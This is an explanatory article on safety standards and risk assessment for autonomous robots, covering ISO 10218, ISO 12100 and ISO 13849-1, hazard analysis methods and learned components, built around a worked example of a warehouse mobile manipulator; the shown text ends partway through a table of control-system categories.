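# Industry standards and risk management in the safety assurance of autonomous robots

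## What safety standards are and which robots they cover

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts in the physical world towards a goal without continuous human control. Such robots carry goods through warehouses, inspect industrial plant and clean floors. Their makers and users assess their safety largely with methods that engineers developed for ordinary machinery: published safety standards, a documented study of what could go wrong, and evidence that the protective functions work.

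Autonomy comes in degrees. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from the current state and from sensing, without human intervention. This definition is broad enough to include an arm that only repeats a taught path. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define an autonomous system more narrowly, as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path while a person elsewhere chooses its destination.

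A mobile manipulator is a robot with an arm mounted on a moving base. For example, a factory might use one with a wheeled base, a gripper on its arm, and cameras to carry parts. The robot takes a box of parts from a rack, drives along an aisle where workers also walk, and sets the box down at an assembly station. A neural network identifies boxes, racks and people in the camera images. The network is a learned component, which means that its behaviour comes from training data, whereas the software that turns the wheels follows rules an engineer wrote.

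A hazard is a potential source of harm. The aisle robot's hazards include its swinging arm, the weight of its platform at speed, its closing gripper and a box that slips. Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. The heavy platform is a hazard even in an empty aisle, but it poses far more risk in a busy one. A risk assessment is the documented process of finding the hazards, estimating their risks and deciding which risks the maker must reduce.

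Engineers then have to show that the reductions work. Verification confirms, by objective evidence, that the robot meets its stated requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. For example, a test team verifies the platform's braking distance by measuring it and checking that it is within the specified limit. To validate the braking distance, the team shows that it is short enough for this aisle, which has a blind corner by the loading door.

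Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare different robots. In *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, Winfield and Studley (2023) trace the word to rifle testing, where testers fixed guns to a bench so that a marksman's hand would not affect the spread of shots. They describe benchmarks as informal standards, which research communities write without the formal drafting and approval that a standards body requires.

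### Who writes a standard, and how

BS 0, the British standard for standards, defines a standard as a document that its drafters agree on by consensus and a recognised body then approves. It gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Winfield and Studley distinguish specifications, test methods and procedures from guidelines and vocabularies. A product can conform to or be measured against documents in the first group, but typically not those in the second. Most of the robot safety standards are specifications.

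ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft the standards, mostly through working groups of expert volunteers. Committee TC 299 handles robots and TC 110 handles driverless trucks, a split that causes problems for the aisle robot. The introduction to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists robot manufacturers, integrators (the firms that build a robot into a working installation) and health and safety bodies as the parties with a direct interest in robot safety. It also lists employers, workers and their unions among those affected by the resulting level of safety.

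A draft moves through numbered stages, and ISO publishes the number so that anyone can follow its progress. Members first vote on a proposal for new work (stage 10). A working group then writes a working draft (stage 20), which becomes a committee draft (stage 30) for the committee's members to comment on. The next version, the Draft International Standard (stage 40), goes to a twelve-week ballot. All national members then have two months to vote yes or no on the final draft (stage 50). ISO approves it if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative; otherwise the text returns to the committee. Stage 60 is publication. Digits after a decimal point show progress within a stage, so 30.20 means members have begun to study a committee draft.

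Agreement on these terms is slow and can fail. The second Draft International Standard for the revision of ISO 12100, on which all other machinery safety standards are based, was voted down. According to CEN-CENELEC's report on the European side of the work, *Revision of EN ISO 12100 'Safety of Machinery' Reaches Critical Stage*, one of the most contentious points was the phrase "tolerable risk". Committees use the term internationally, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation does not recognise it and refers to "residual risk" instead. The European Trade Union Confederation has pressed for the EU wording. A third draft went out for comment in July 2026, according to BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026).

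Under BS 0, compliance with a standard is voluntary unless regulation directly requires it, though a contract can make it a commercial necessity. For example, a buyer might write ISO 10218 into a purchase order. Regulators also rely on standards when they decide what to accept, so many voluntary standards have considerable practical force.

China's industry ministry announced a plan on 2 December 2026 for mandatory national standards on humanoid robots, according to 周 and 张's (2026) Xinhua report, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. One standard would set requirements for ethical design, such as a continuous reminder that the machine is a robot. Eight other projects cover topics including electrical and mechanical safety. The ministry opened the plan for comment from 3 to 9 December, so these are still proposals to write standards, and none binds manufacturers yet.

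### The three tiers of machinery standards

Machinery standards form a hierarchy. Type A standards, at the top, set out principles for all machines. The one that matters for robots is ISO 12100, which gives a general method for assessing and reducing risk. Type B standards each cover a single topic across many machines. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) divides them into B1 standards on particular aspects of safety, such as safety distances, noise or the reliability of control systems (ISO 13849-1), and B2 standards on safeguards, such as emergency stops (ISO 13850) or two-hand controls. Type C standards give detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines, as ISO 10218 does for industrial robots.

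Where a type C standard differs from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence for machines designed and built to it. This is because a committee that knows one machine well can settle questions that a general standard has to leave open. For instance, ISO 13849-1 grades how reliably a protective function works on a scale from a to e, and ISO 10218-1 sets the grade that most industrial robots need.

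A maker whose machine has no type C standard has to rely on the more general type A and type B standards and work out the specifics alone. ISO's robotics committee is drafting an intermediate standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was a working draft in June 2026. It would be a type B1 standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its draft scope excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or the service robot standard, so it appears to set minimum requirements for the robots those standards miss.

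### What the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 changed

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm can't do its job until it has a tool, a task and a place to be installed. Part 2 is for the integrator, who supplies those things. Part 1 was first published in 2006, and Part 2 followed in 2011. Robots that work beside people without a fence then spread through factories, and ISO covered them in 2016 with a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. New editions of both parts were published in February 2025. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that they took nearly eight years of work.

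*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions chapter by chapter. Part 1 went from 38 defined terms to 81, in 14 thematic groups. Part 2 went from 15 to more than 80, largely because it now repeats Part 1's vocabulary so that an integrator can work from one document. Part 1's design chapter roughly tripled in length. The table that matches each design requirement with a way to check it grew from 8 pages to nearly 19.

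The 2011 edition of Part 1 gave six paragraphs of guidance on risk assessment, with a list of points to consider. The 2025 edition replaces them with a single requirement to assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100. Part 2 also refers the integrator to ISO 12100 for the method, but it calls for more information as input to the assessment. Its list of tasks to consider has grown from 10 to 22, ranging from commissioning to disposal.

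The revision also sorts robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is Class II. In 2011 one general requirement for the reliability of safety functions, grade d, applied to all robots. Class I robots now need only grade b, which allows cheaper safety hardware on small, weak, slow arms. The aisle robot would still need grade d as a Class II robot, because holding up a 10-kilogram box takes about 98 newtons, nearly twice the Class I limit on force.

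The cybersecurity requirements are entirely new. The manufacturer has to assess whether an attack on the robot could endanger people and, if so, add measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. ISO limits these requirements to threats that affect robot safety, which excludes, for example, the theft of production data.

Most of ISO/TS 15066 has moved into Part 2, including its limits on contact force and its rules for keeping robots and people apart. The revision also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, because collaboration does not depend on the robot alone. For example, an arm that can safely bump into a worker becomes dangerous when fitted with a blade. The change is a sound correction to how vendors describe their products, and it moves considerable responsibility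 from the manufacturer to the integrator.

### Which standard covers which robot

Standards for mobile robots are less settled, because several are still drafts. In August 2026, the valid edition for driverless trucks was ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023). Its successor, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), was at the Draft International Standard stage. The United States has its own series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). ANSI reports that A3 reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes and that the series now has a third part, on the duties of users. IFR's *New U.S. Standard Sets the Bar for Industrial Mobile Robot Safety*, an article by the International Federation of Robotics, describes what the series excludes, but it was written before the standard was published.

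The main standard for robots outside industry is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace it, with a wider scope that includes commercial service robots. ISO (2025) registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025. In mid-June 2026 the draft was still at that stage (50.00), with no ballot under way.

Two other ISO projects concern mobile robots in factories. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is for machines that need active control to stay upright, such as legged robots, and *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* is for other industrial robots that travel on the ground. The table gives the stages of the ISO robotics projects as ISO listed them in mid-June 2026.

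| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | The industrial robot as partly completed machinery | Service, medical, consumer, military, underwater and space robots; hazards of mobility | Third edition, February 2025 |
| ISO 10218-2 | The robot application: robot, tool, workpiece, task program and supporting machines | Military, medical, aerospace and domestic uses; mobility | Second edition, February 2025 |
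| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems, including autonomous mobile robots | Public zones and public roads; trucks on rails; remote-controlled trucks | 2023 edition valid; revision at Draft International Standard in 2026 |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 (United States) | Industrial mobile robots, with one part each for maker, integrator and user | Airborne, waterborne, people-carrying and teleoperated machines; vehicles on a fixed path; places open to the public | Part 1 of 2020, reaffirmed 2026; Part 2 of 2023; Part 3 of 2026 |
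| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots (2014 edition); personal and commercial service robots (revision) | Industrial and medical robots (revision) | 2014 edition current; revision a final draft in mid-June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Non-industrial settings; robots that people ride or wear; floor cleaners | Committee draft in mid-June 2026 |
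| ISO 26058-1 | Industrial mobile robots travelling on the ground | Trucks under ISO 3691-4; balancing robots; non-industrial settings | Working draft in mid-June 2026 |

### The aisle robot between the standards

The manufacturer of a robot arm builds it to ISO 10218-1, and the integrator who fits the gripper and writes the task program works to ISO 10218-2. The standard still applies when the arm is mounted on a mobile platform, because the 2025 definition of an industrial robot includes robots fixed to mobile platforms. However, ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards that come from driving.

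Those hazards fall under ISO 3691-4, whose scope gives "autonomous mobile robot" as an example of a driverless truck. The standard also has an annex on preparing the zone where the truck operates, since the condition of that zone has a large effect on safety. In its proposal for the new mobile robot standard, ISO states that the truck standard does not address how to integrate attachments such as robot arms, and that users are confused by the gaps and overlaps in the existing standards.

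The gaps between the two standards are easiest to see in hazards that arise only when the arm and platform are combined. If the platform drives off while the arm is extended over one side, the arm could hit something at driving speed. Someone who assessed the arm on a fixed base had no reason to consider such a collision, and someone who assessed the platform assumed a known outline. A platform that is stable on its own may also tip over if the arm swings a heavy box outwards on a slope. The overlaps take time to deal with too, because both standards contain requirements for emergency stops and the integrator has to satisfy both sets with one machine.

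The planned ISO 26058-1 may close the gap, but its draft scope excludes industrial trucks, which ISO 3691-4 covers, and ISO counts autonomous mobile robots among those trucks. Which standard applies to the aisle robot could therefore depend on whether it is classed as a truck with an arm or as a mobile robot that carries things. A separate part on integrating such robots into applications, where most of the combined hazards would belong, is to follow. An American integrator is better placed, because R15.08 is written for mobile robots and has a part on deploying them at a particular site. Even so, ANSI's "Industrial Mobile Robots Package" contains four different standards.

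All of these standards depend on who will be near the robot. ISO 10218 is written for workplaces where the public is excluded and everyone present is a working adult, and R15.08 is written for people trained in how to behave around the robot. If the manufacturer sells the same machine to a supermarket to restock shelves during opening hours, neither condition holds. The truck standard also excludes public zones and refers the reader to ISO 13482. The manufacturer therefore has to start again with a different standard, even though the hardware is unchanged.

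None of these standards clearly covers the robot's learned vision. The contents list of ISO 10218-1:2025 includes topics from mechanical strength to lasers but has no heading for learned components, and Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards contained little, if anything, on autonomy or uncertainty. If the vision network only locates boxes, a mistake usually means a missed grasp, and separate protective devices can still keep people safe. If the robot relies on the network to detect a person and stop, the network becomes part of a safety function and has to reach the reliability grade that the standard sets, using methods that engineers devised for circuits and written code.

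No type C standard specifies how to handle the aisle robot's combined hazards or its network. The integrator therefore has to rely on ISO 12100 and a risk assessment of the whole machine in the aisle where it will work.

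## How a robot's risks are assessed and reduced

ISO 12100 sets out risk assessment as a loop. The designer defines the limits of the machine, identifies its hazards, estimates the risk from each one and evaluates whether that risk is already low enough. If it isn't, the designer reduces it and repeats the process. In the scope text of the revised standard, which the Finnish standards association SFS published for comment, "designer" can include the manufacturer, the integrator and the supplier. For the aisle robot, it is mainly the integrator. The same text limits the standard to harm to people, so a dropped box of expensive parts matters only if it could injure someone.

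### The steps of the loop

Assessors set the robot's limits first because every later judgement depends on them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of the revision, groups them into use, space, time and other limits. The aisle robot's use limits might be boxes of up to 10 kilograms, a dry and level floor, and trained adults nearby. Its space limits include the width of the aisle and the reach of the arm. Time limits cover how long parts such as the brakes last, and other limits include lighting and dust.

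The limits have to cover the machine's whole life, from transport to cleaning and repair. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) explain in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* that the designer also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the aisle, someone will eventually ride on the platform. Leaving out a likely user can lead to injury. At a tournament in Moscow, a chess-playing robot broke its seven-year-old opponent's finger. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, attribute this to poor integration and an inadequate risk assessment, which had not allowed for a child's unpredictable movements.

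When identifying hazards, the designer distinguishes the hazard itself from the hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it, and the hazardous event, which leads to harm. *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2018) describes a worker who is changing a tool on a lathe while the robot that feeds the lathe is on standby. The hazard is the robot's movement, the situation is that the worker stands in its path, and the event is a controller fault that sends a start command. The designer can reduce the hazard with a lighter, slower arm, prevent the situation with a fence, or make the event less likely with a more reliable controller.

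Risk estimation rates the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. In the lathe example, the worker could die and is exposed for ten minutes, twice a shift. The worker has little chance of getting away because their back is turned, they are wearing hearing protection and the end of the arm moves at about 2 metres per second. It is hard to estimate whether a person could avoid harm because that depends on their behaviour. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) analyses a set of industrial scenarios and finds that identical ones can end differently depending on what the person does.

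Finally, the designer evaluates the result. ISO 12100 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so the designer relies on judgement, comparison with similar machines and national law, such as the British duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

### Why the order of reduction is fixed

In *AI at work*, Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) list the three levels of risk reduction in ISO 12100: inherently safe design, technical protective measures, and information for users. The designer has to work through them in that order, so a guard is acceptable only if the hazard can't be removed, and a warning sign only if a guard can't be fitted.

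Suppose the loaded aisle robot weighs 300 kilograms and drives at 1.5 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 300 × 1.5², or about 340 joules. Halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter, about 84 joules, and gives people longer to move. Limiting the speed this way is a design measure, and it works even if every sensor on the robot fails, provided the motors cannot exceed the lower speed. A laser scanner that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it is a safeguard. It may protect people very well, but only while the scanner, wiring and brakes all work. Floor markings and training are information, which helps only if people notice, remember and act on it.

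Hamrikova and colleagues summarise tests at the German Aerospace Center that illustrate how much can depend on a safeguard. Researchers fitted a lightweight robot with sharp tools, such as a knife and a screwdriver, and drove them into soft biological material. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deeply. With force detection and automatic stopping switched on, the researchers saw no injuries. Because the robot still carried a sharp tool, a fault or a wrong setting would have brought the danger back. Replacing the knife with a blunt tool, where the task allows it, removes the dependence on the safeguard.

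According to Hamrikova and colleagues, the main causes of 77 American robot accidents included missing or easily bypassed guards, failure to isolate power during maintenance, inadequate warnings and untrained workers. Most of these causes were failures of safeguards or information.

The designer repeats the assessment after each change, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. A fence around the arm's working area could form a gap that traps a hand. If the robot drives slowly, it stays in the aisle longer, which increases workers' exposure to it and may tempt them to squeeze past.

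### Three hazards of the aisle robot

The same 77 accidents give some idea of how severe the harm could be. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) draws them from reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, which mostly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in fractures of the legs and feet. The aisle robot combines an arm with a moving base, so its designer has to expect both kinds of injury. Employers file these reports only for severe injuries, so the figures don't show how often contact with a robot causes serious harm.

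ISO 13849-1 contains a risk graph that turns such estimates into a required performance level, the grade of reliability that a safety function has to reach. The graph has three branches:

- Severity is S1 for slight, normally reversible injury and S2 for serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
- Exposure is F1 if it is infrequent or short and F2 if it is frequent or long.
- Avoidability is P1 if a person could avoid the harm under specific conditions and P2 if they scarcely could.

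The designer applies the graph to the risk that remains after any design changes, without counting the safety function. The table shows the results for three hazards of the aisle robot, based on assumed figures for how people work near it.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Avoidability | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm crushes a hand against the rack | S2: amputated finger | F1: a worker straightens a box twice a shift, for about a minute | P2: the arm starts with the hand already in the gap | d |
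| The platform hits someone walking in the aisle | S2: broken leg or pelvis | F2: workers use the aisle all day | P1 in the open aisle; P2 at the blind corner | d; e at the corner |
| The vision misses a crouching worker and the platform drives on | S2: injury to the head or chest, possibly fatal | F1: a few times a shift, briefly | P2: the worker is looking down and cannot get up in time | d |

For the collision in the aisle, the likely injury is a broken leg, and a broken pelvis is possible, so the integrator chooses S2. Under the standard's guidance, exposure is rated F2 when people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. The designer may choose F1 if people enter no more often than that and are exposed for a total of at most a twentieth of the operating time, which is 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Workers walk along the aisle constantly, so the rating is F2. In the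 open stretch they can see the robot coming and step aside, which gives P1.

If the grades a to e are numbered 1 to 5, the graph gives a required grade of 1 + 2s + f + p, where s, f and p are 1 for S2, F2 and P2, and 0 otherwise. The open aisle scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4, which is grade d. At the blind corner nobody has time to react, so p becomes 1 and the function that stops the platform for people needs grade e, the highest. The integrator could buy hardware that reaches grade e, but it is cheaper to clear the shelves that block the view and limit the robot to a very low speed at the corner. If people can then get out of the way, the requirement drops back to d.

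The crouching worker also leads to grade d. The moving platform is the hazard, and the missed detection is the hazardous event. The grade applies to whatever detects people and stops the platform, whether that is a laser scanner or the network. ISO 13849-1 lets a designer go one grade lower after showing, from reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines, that the hazardous event is improbable, but a newly trained network in this aisle has no such history.

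### How far assessors agree

The graph's inputs are judgements, so its result is less exact than it looks. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah tested how much the result also depends on the choice of tool. Two teams of researchers applied 31 risk estimation tools to the same 20 hazardous situations and settled their differences by discussion, so the remaining variation came mainly from the tools. After conversion to a common scale, the average risk across the 20 situations ranged from 37.5% with one tool to 91.7% with another. The robot at the lathe received the highest possible rating from 16 tools and the lowest from one. A risk graph with two levels of severity, like the one in ISO 13849-1, placed the robot in the second-lowest of its six classes. Tools with more parameters were not obviously better. Those with two parameters averaged 68.8% and those with four averaged 68.3%, with a wide spread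 in both groups.

In the 2018 study, Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues measured how much users of the tools agree with one another. They gave 25 practitioners with experience in machinery safety written descriptions of four machines, including the lathe robot and an automated guided vehicle in a factory, and asked them to rate each machine on 11 scales. On average, 83% of participants chose the most common answer when rating severity, compared with 49% when rating probability.

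Part of this gap could arise because the severity scales were generally shorter, and people agree more easily on a scale with fewer levels. But the gap remains when the lengths match. A well-constructed four-level severity scale produced 89% agreement, while a four-level probability scale produced 47%. Clearer wording did not close the gap either, since the probability scale with no known flaw produced only 46% agreement.

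A two-level severity scale works well for deaths and scratches, but the typical serious injuries from mobile robots, leg and foot fractures, fall close to its dividing line. When 25 participants used a scale with only "slight" and "serious" injury, they all agreed about a lathe robot that could kill, but 40% rated the harm from a guided vehicle as slight and 60% as serious. The vehicle's stated harm was "contusion, simple fracture", and the scale listed bruises as an example of slight injury and fractures as an example of serious injury. ISO 13849-1 has the same two levels, and its risk graph gives severity double weight. For a vehicle in a busy aisle that people can usually avoid, a rating of slight would lead to grade b and a rating of serious to grade d. Gauthier and colleagues recommend three to five severity levels.

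Unclear standards add to the variation. ISO/TS 15066, the former specification for robots working beside people, contained conflicting definitions of contact between a person and a robot. In their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) assessed a collision scenario with four commercial robots and found that the outcome depended on how the definitions were read. They proposed a decision tree for classifying contact unambiguously.

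Real assessments may vary less than these studies suggest, because colleagues can discuss a hazard and inspect the machine. They could instead vary more, because the researchers gave participants a hazard to rate, while a real team has to find the hazards itself. An integrator should record the reasons for each rating. A type C standard that sets the grade in advance, as ISO 10218-1 does for most robots, removes some of the variation.

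### Three ways to find hazards

ISO 10218-2:2025, as Hamrikova and colleagues quote it, states that an exhaustive list of hazards is impossible because the sources of hazards are often specific to the application. Engineers therefore use structured methods to find hazards, which differ in where they start.

In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, the analyst asks how each component could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. For the aisle robot, the possible failures include a brake that doesn't grip, a wheel sensor that drifts or a camera that stops working. FMEA is the only technique that ISO 10218-1:2025 names for checking design requirements, according to Hamrikova and colleagues. It is weak at identifying harm that occurs when nothing is broken. In the example of the crouching worker, both the camera and the computer that runs the network are working properly.

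**A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** starts from what the system is supposed to do. Engineers in the process industries combined quantities such as flow and temperature with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and asked what each deviation would cause. On the aisle robot, combining "stop command" with "late" describes a platform that brakes after it has hit someone. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) adapts the method to robots by combining the guide words with items from diagrams of the robot's tasks. One example is a motorised walker that helps patients stand up, and one condition for its use is that it stands in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition identifies the risk that a patient tries to stand while the walker is out of position, and may fall.

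This version leaves out hazards unrelated to the task, such as electric shock, which standards already list. The diagrams also don't record environmental conditions such as lighting, although Guiochet acknowledges that lighting could change both the deviations and their consequences. This is a serious omission for a robot that relies on cameras, and the analyst would have to add lighting by hand.

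**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** starts with a diagram of the system's controllers, human and automatic, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for the wrong length of time. For example, "drive on" is dangerous when a worker is crouching ahead, and a controller might give that command because the vision system wrongly reports that the aisle is clear. The analysis therefore includes the missed worker even though no component has failed. However, STPA doesn't estimate how often this will happen, and it depends on a complete diagram. If the analyst leaves out a forklift driver who shares the aisle, the analysis will probably miss the hazards that involve the driver.

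Studies on robots report how many hazards each method found, but the counts need careful interpretation. Guiochet's team analysed three machines. The one most similar to the aisle robot was a mobile manipulator that carried boxes of parts between shelves and workstations. One analyst considered 2,520 possible deviations for it and found 28 hazards. The analysis of a similar factory robot found 21 hazards from 1,694 deviations. The analysis of the walker found 16 hazards, six of which a workshop between a safety analyst and robot experts had already identified. Each study took less than half a month of one person's work.

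The comparison on the walker gives HAZOP-UML an advantage, because the later analysis had detailed models to work from and was done by the laboratory that developed the method. The results may also depend heavily on the analyst. One person judged 6% of the deviations to be meaningful for the first factory robot, and a different person judged 45% to be meaningful for the second. Differences between the robots may explain some of this gap, but the machines were similar.

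*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* reports 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors for a robot that helps people put on shoes. The researchers used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP, to find the first group and STPA to find the second. Because they aimed the two methods at different kinds of error, the totals don't show which method is better. SHARD's total is also higher partly because applying five guide words at each of 20 points in the task gives 100 entries. Even together, the methods could miss problems with the timing of joint actions and the effects of pets or relatives nearby.

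In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied the same pair of methods to a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading what the system was doing, rather than from failed parts. An FMEA alone would probably have missed many of them.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) provides a fairer comparison, though for software. Participants who used STPA were 12% more effective on average than those who used FMEA, but needed 22 minutes longer. It is unknown whether this carries over to robots. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that it is difficult to establish whether any method has found all the causes of a hazard, because nobody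 has the complete list. Using two methods with different starting points is therefore a sensible precaution. For the aisle robot, FMEA would suit the brakes and sensors, and STPA would suit the decisions about when to drive.

### Where learning strains the process

Everything so far assumes that the designer can state the machine's limits and foresee its hazards. A learned component weakens both assumptions. The aisle robot's network detects people reliably in conditions that resemble its training images, but no engineer wrote down where that resemblance ends. Even if the stated limits specify "normal indoor lighting", the network may fail when low winter sun shines through the loading door. More generally, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

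One remedy is to freeze the network after training, so that the robot in use still matches the one the integrator assessed. This is worth doing, but the robot's behaviour can still change. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can store records or skills in memory and reuse them later without changing the network's parameters. Two robots with identical networks could therefore act differently after a month in different buildings. An integrator who wants fixed limits has to control the memory as well as the network.

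ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report on how machine learning can affect the safety of machinery. It explains how to consider learned components in the risk assessment when they are designed to act within specific limits. It excludes machine learning "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects" and safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors.

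The report may or may not cover the aisle robot. It covers a network that only locates boxes, inside a fixed working area. If the integrator also relies on that network to detect people and stop the platform, the network becomes a safety-related sensor and the report no longer applies. The report also excludes a robot that teaches itself new routes or ways of gripping without stated bounds. These exclusions are reasonable, since a committee can't give a method for foreseeing effects that it calls unpredictable, but they leave integrators without the report's guidance in the cases where they most need it.

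The 2025 draft revision of ISO 12100 goes a little further, adding a reference to the "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the clause on identifying hazards. It also adds a clause on remote software updates, which is how a retrained network would normally reach a robot. The reminder to consider self-evolving behaviour is useful, but designers still need a way to do so. Researchers are adapting the older methods. For example, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to systems with learned components.

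A practical approach is to focus more on what the machine can do than on predicting why. Nobody can list every image that might cause the network to make an error, but the harmful results are far fewer: the platform drives when it should stop, drives too fast or turns the wrong way, or the arm moves while someone is within reach. The integrator can assume that the network may cause any of these at any time, rate the severity, and reduce the risk by means that don't depend on the network being right. This keeps the ISO 12100 process workable, although it doesn't take into account that the network is often right.

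### Managing risk across an organisation

Companies also manage risk across all their activities, and the standards for this use much of the same vocabulary for a different activity. ISO 31000 (2018) defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad and can concern money or reputation as well as injury. It gives organisations guidance on setting risk criteria, assigning responsibility and reviewing the results. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the same approach to organisations that develop or use AI. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

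A company that follows these documents sets policies, names the people who answer for decisions, keeps a register of its AI systems and establishes a routine for monitoring them. Under ISO 12100, it produces a file on one machine that lists the machine's limits, its hazards, the measures against each hazard and the risk that remains.

The register can't replace the file, because the integrator couldn't use it to find out how fast the platform may pass the blind corner. The two approaches also differ in what counts as dealing with a risk. Under ISO 31000, a company may insure against a risk or knowingly accept it in pursuit of an opportunity. Insurance doesn't prevent injuries, so it isn't one of the three levels of risk reduction in ISO 12100.

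A robot's risk assessment file can't replace the organization's risk register. Even a perfect assessment of the aisle robot doesn't establish who may approve a new version of its network, or whether a near miss in one warehouse is reported to the engineers responsible for the same robot in forty others. European standards bodies are drafting a document that ties AI risk management more closely to individual products. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) links the draft to the EU's AI Act. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

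Both kinds of process apply when something changes. Suppose the supplier of the aisle robot's vision system sends a retrained network that recognises boxes better. The company's procedures should prevent anyone from installing it until someone with the authority to refuse it has seen a new risk assessment. The integrator therefore has to restart the ISO 12100 loop and check whether the new network still detects a worker crouching in the aisle.

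## How a protective function is designed and given a reliability figure

The risk assessment set a required grade, mostly d, for each function that protects people from the aisle robot. The integrator now has to build those functions and show that each meets its required grade. A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately increase the risk, such as stopping the platform when someone steps in front of it. ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers how to design the parts of the control system that perform such functions.

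Engineers describe a safety function as a chain of detection, evaluation and reaction. On the aisle robot, a laser scanner detects a person. A safety controller, a computer that constantly checks itself, evaluates the scanner's signal and triggers a stop. Two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) then cut the power to the drive motors. If any of these three steps fails, the robot keeps moving.

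The motors usually lie outside the chain. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, places the end of the chain at the outputs of the parts that switch the power. This works if the machine is harmless without power. But gravity can still pull down a box that the aisle robot's arm has raised, so the designer also has to provide something like a mechanical brake and count it as part of the safety function.

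### The four inputs

The reliability figure for a safety function is its PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting people. A scanner fault that halts the robot is therefore not a dangerous failure. The 2023 edition shortens the name to PFH and defines it as an average frequency, but the figure is used in the same way.

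Four properties of the hardware determine the figure. The most basic is the category, which describes how the circuit is built. A channel is one complete path from sensor to switch, and a circuit with two channels can still stop the machine when one has failed. The table follows *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), an earlier guide to the 2015 edition from the same institute. The 2023 edition keeps the five categories but changes the definition of category 2.

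| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable components | Can disable the function | b |
| 1 | One channel of components with a good record in safety use | Can disable the function, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel, tested regularly by separate equipment | Can disable the function until the next test | d |
| 3 | Usually two channels, with some fault detection | Function still works, but undetected faults can build up | e |
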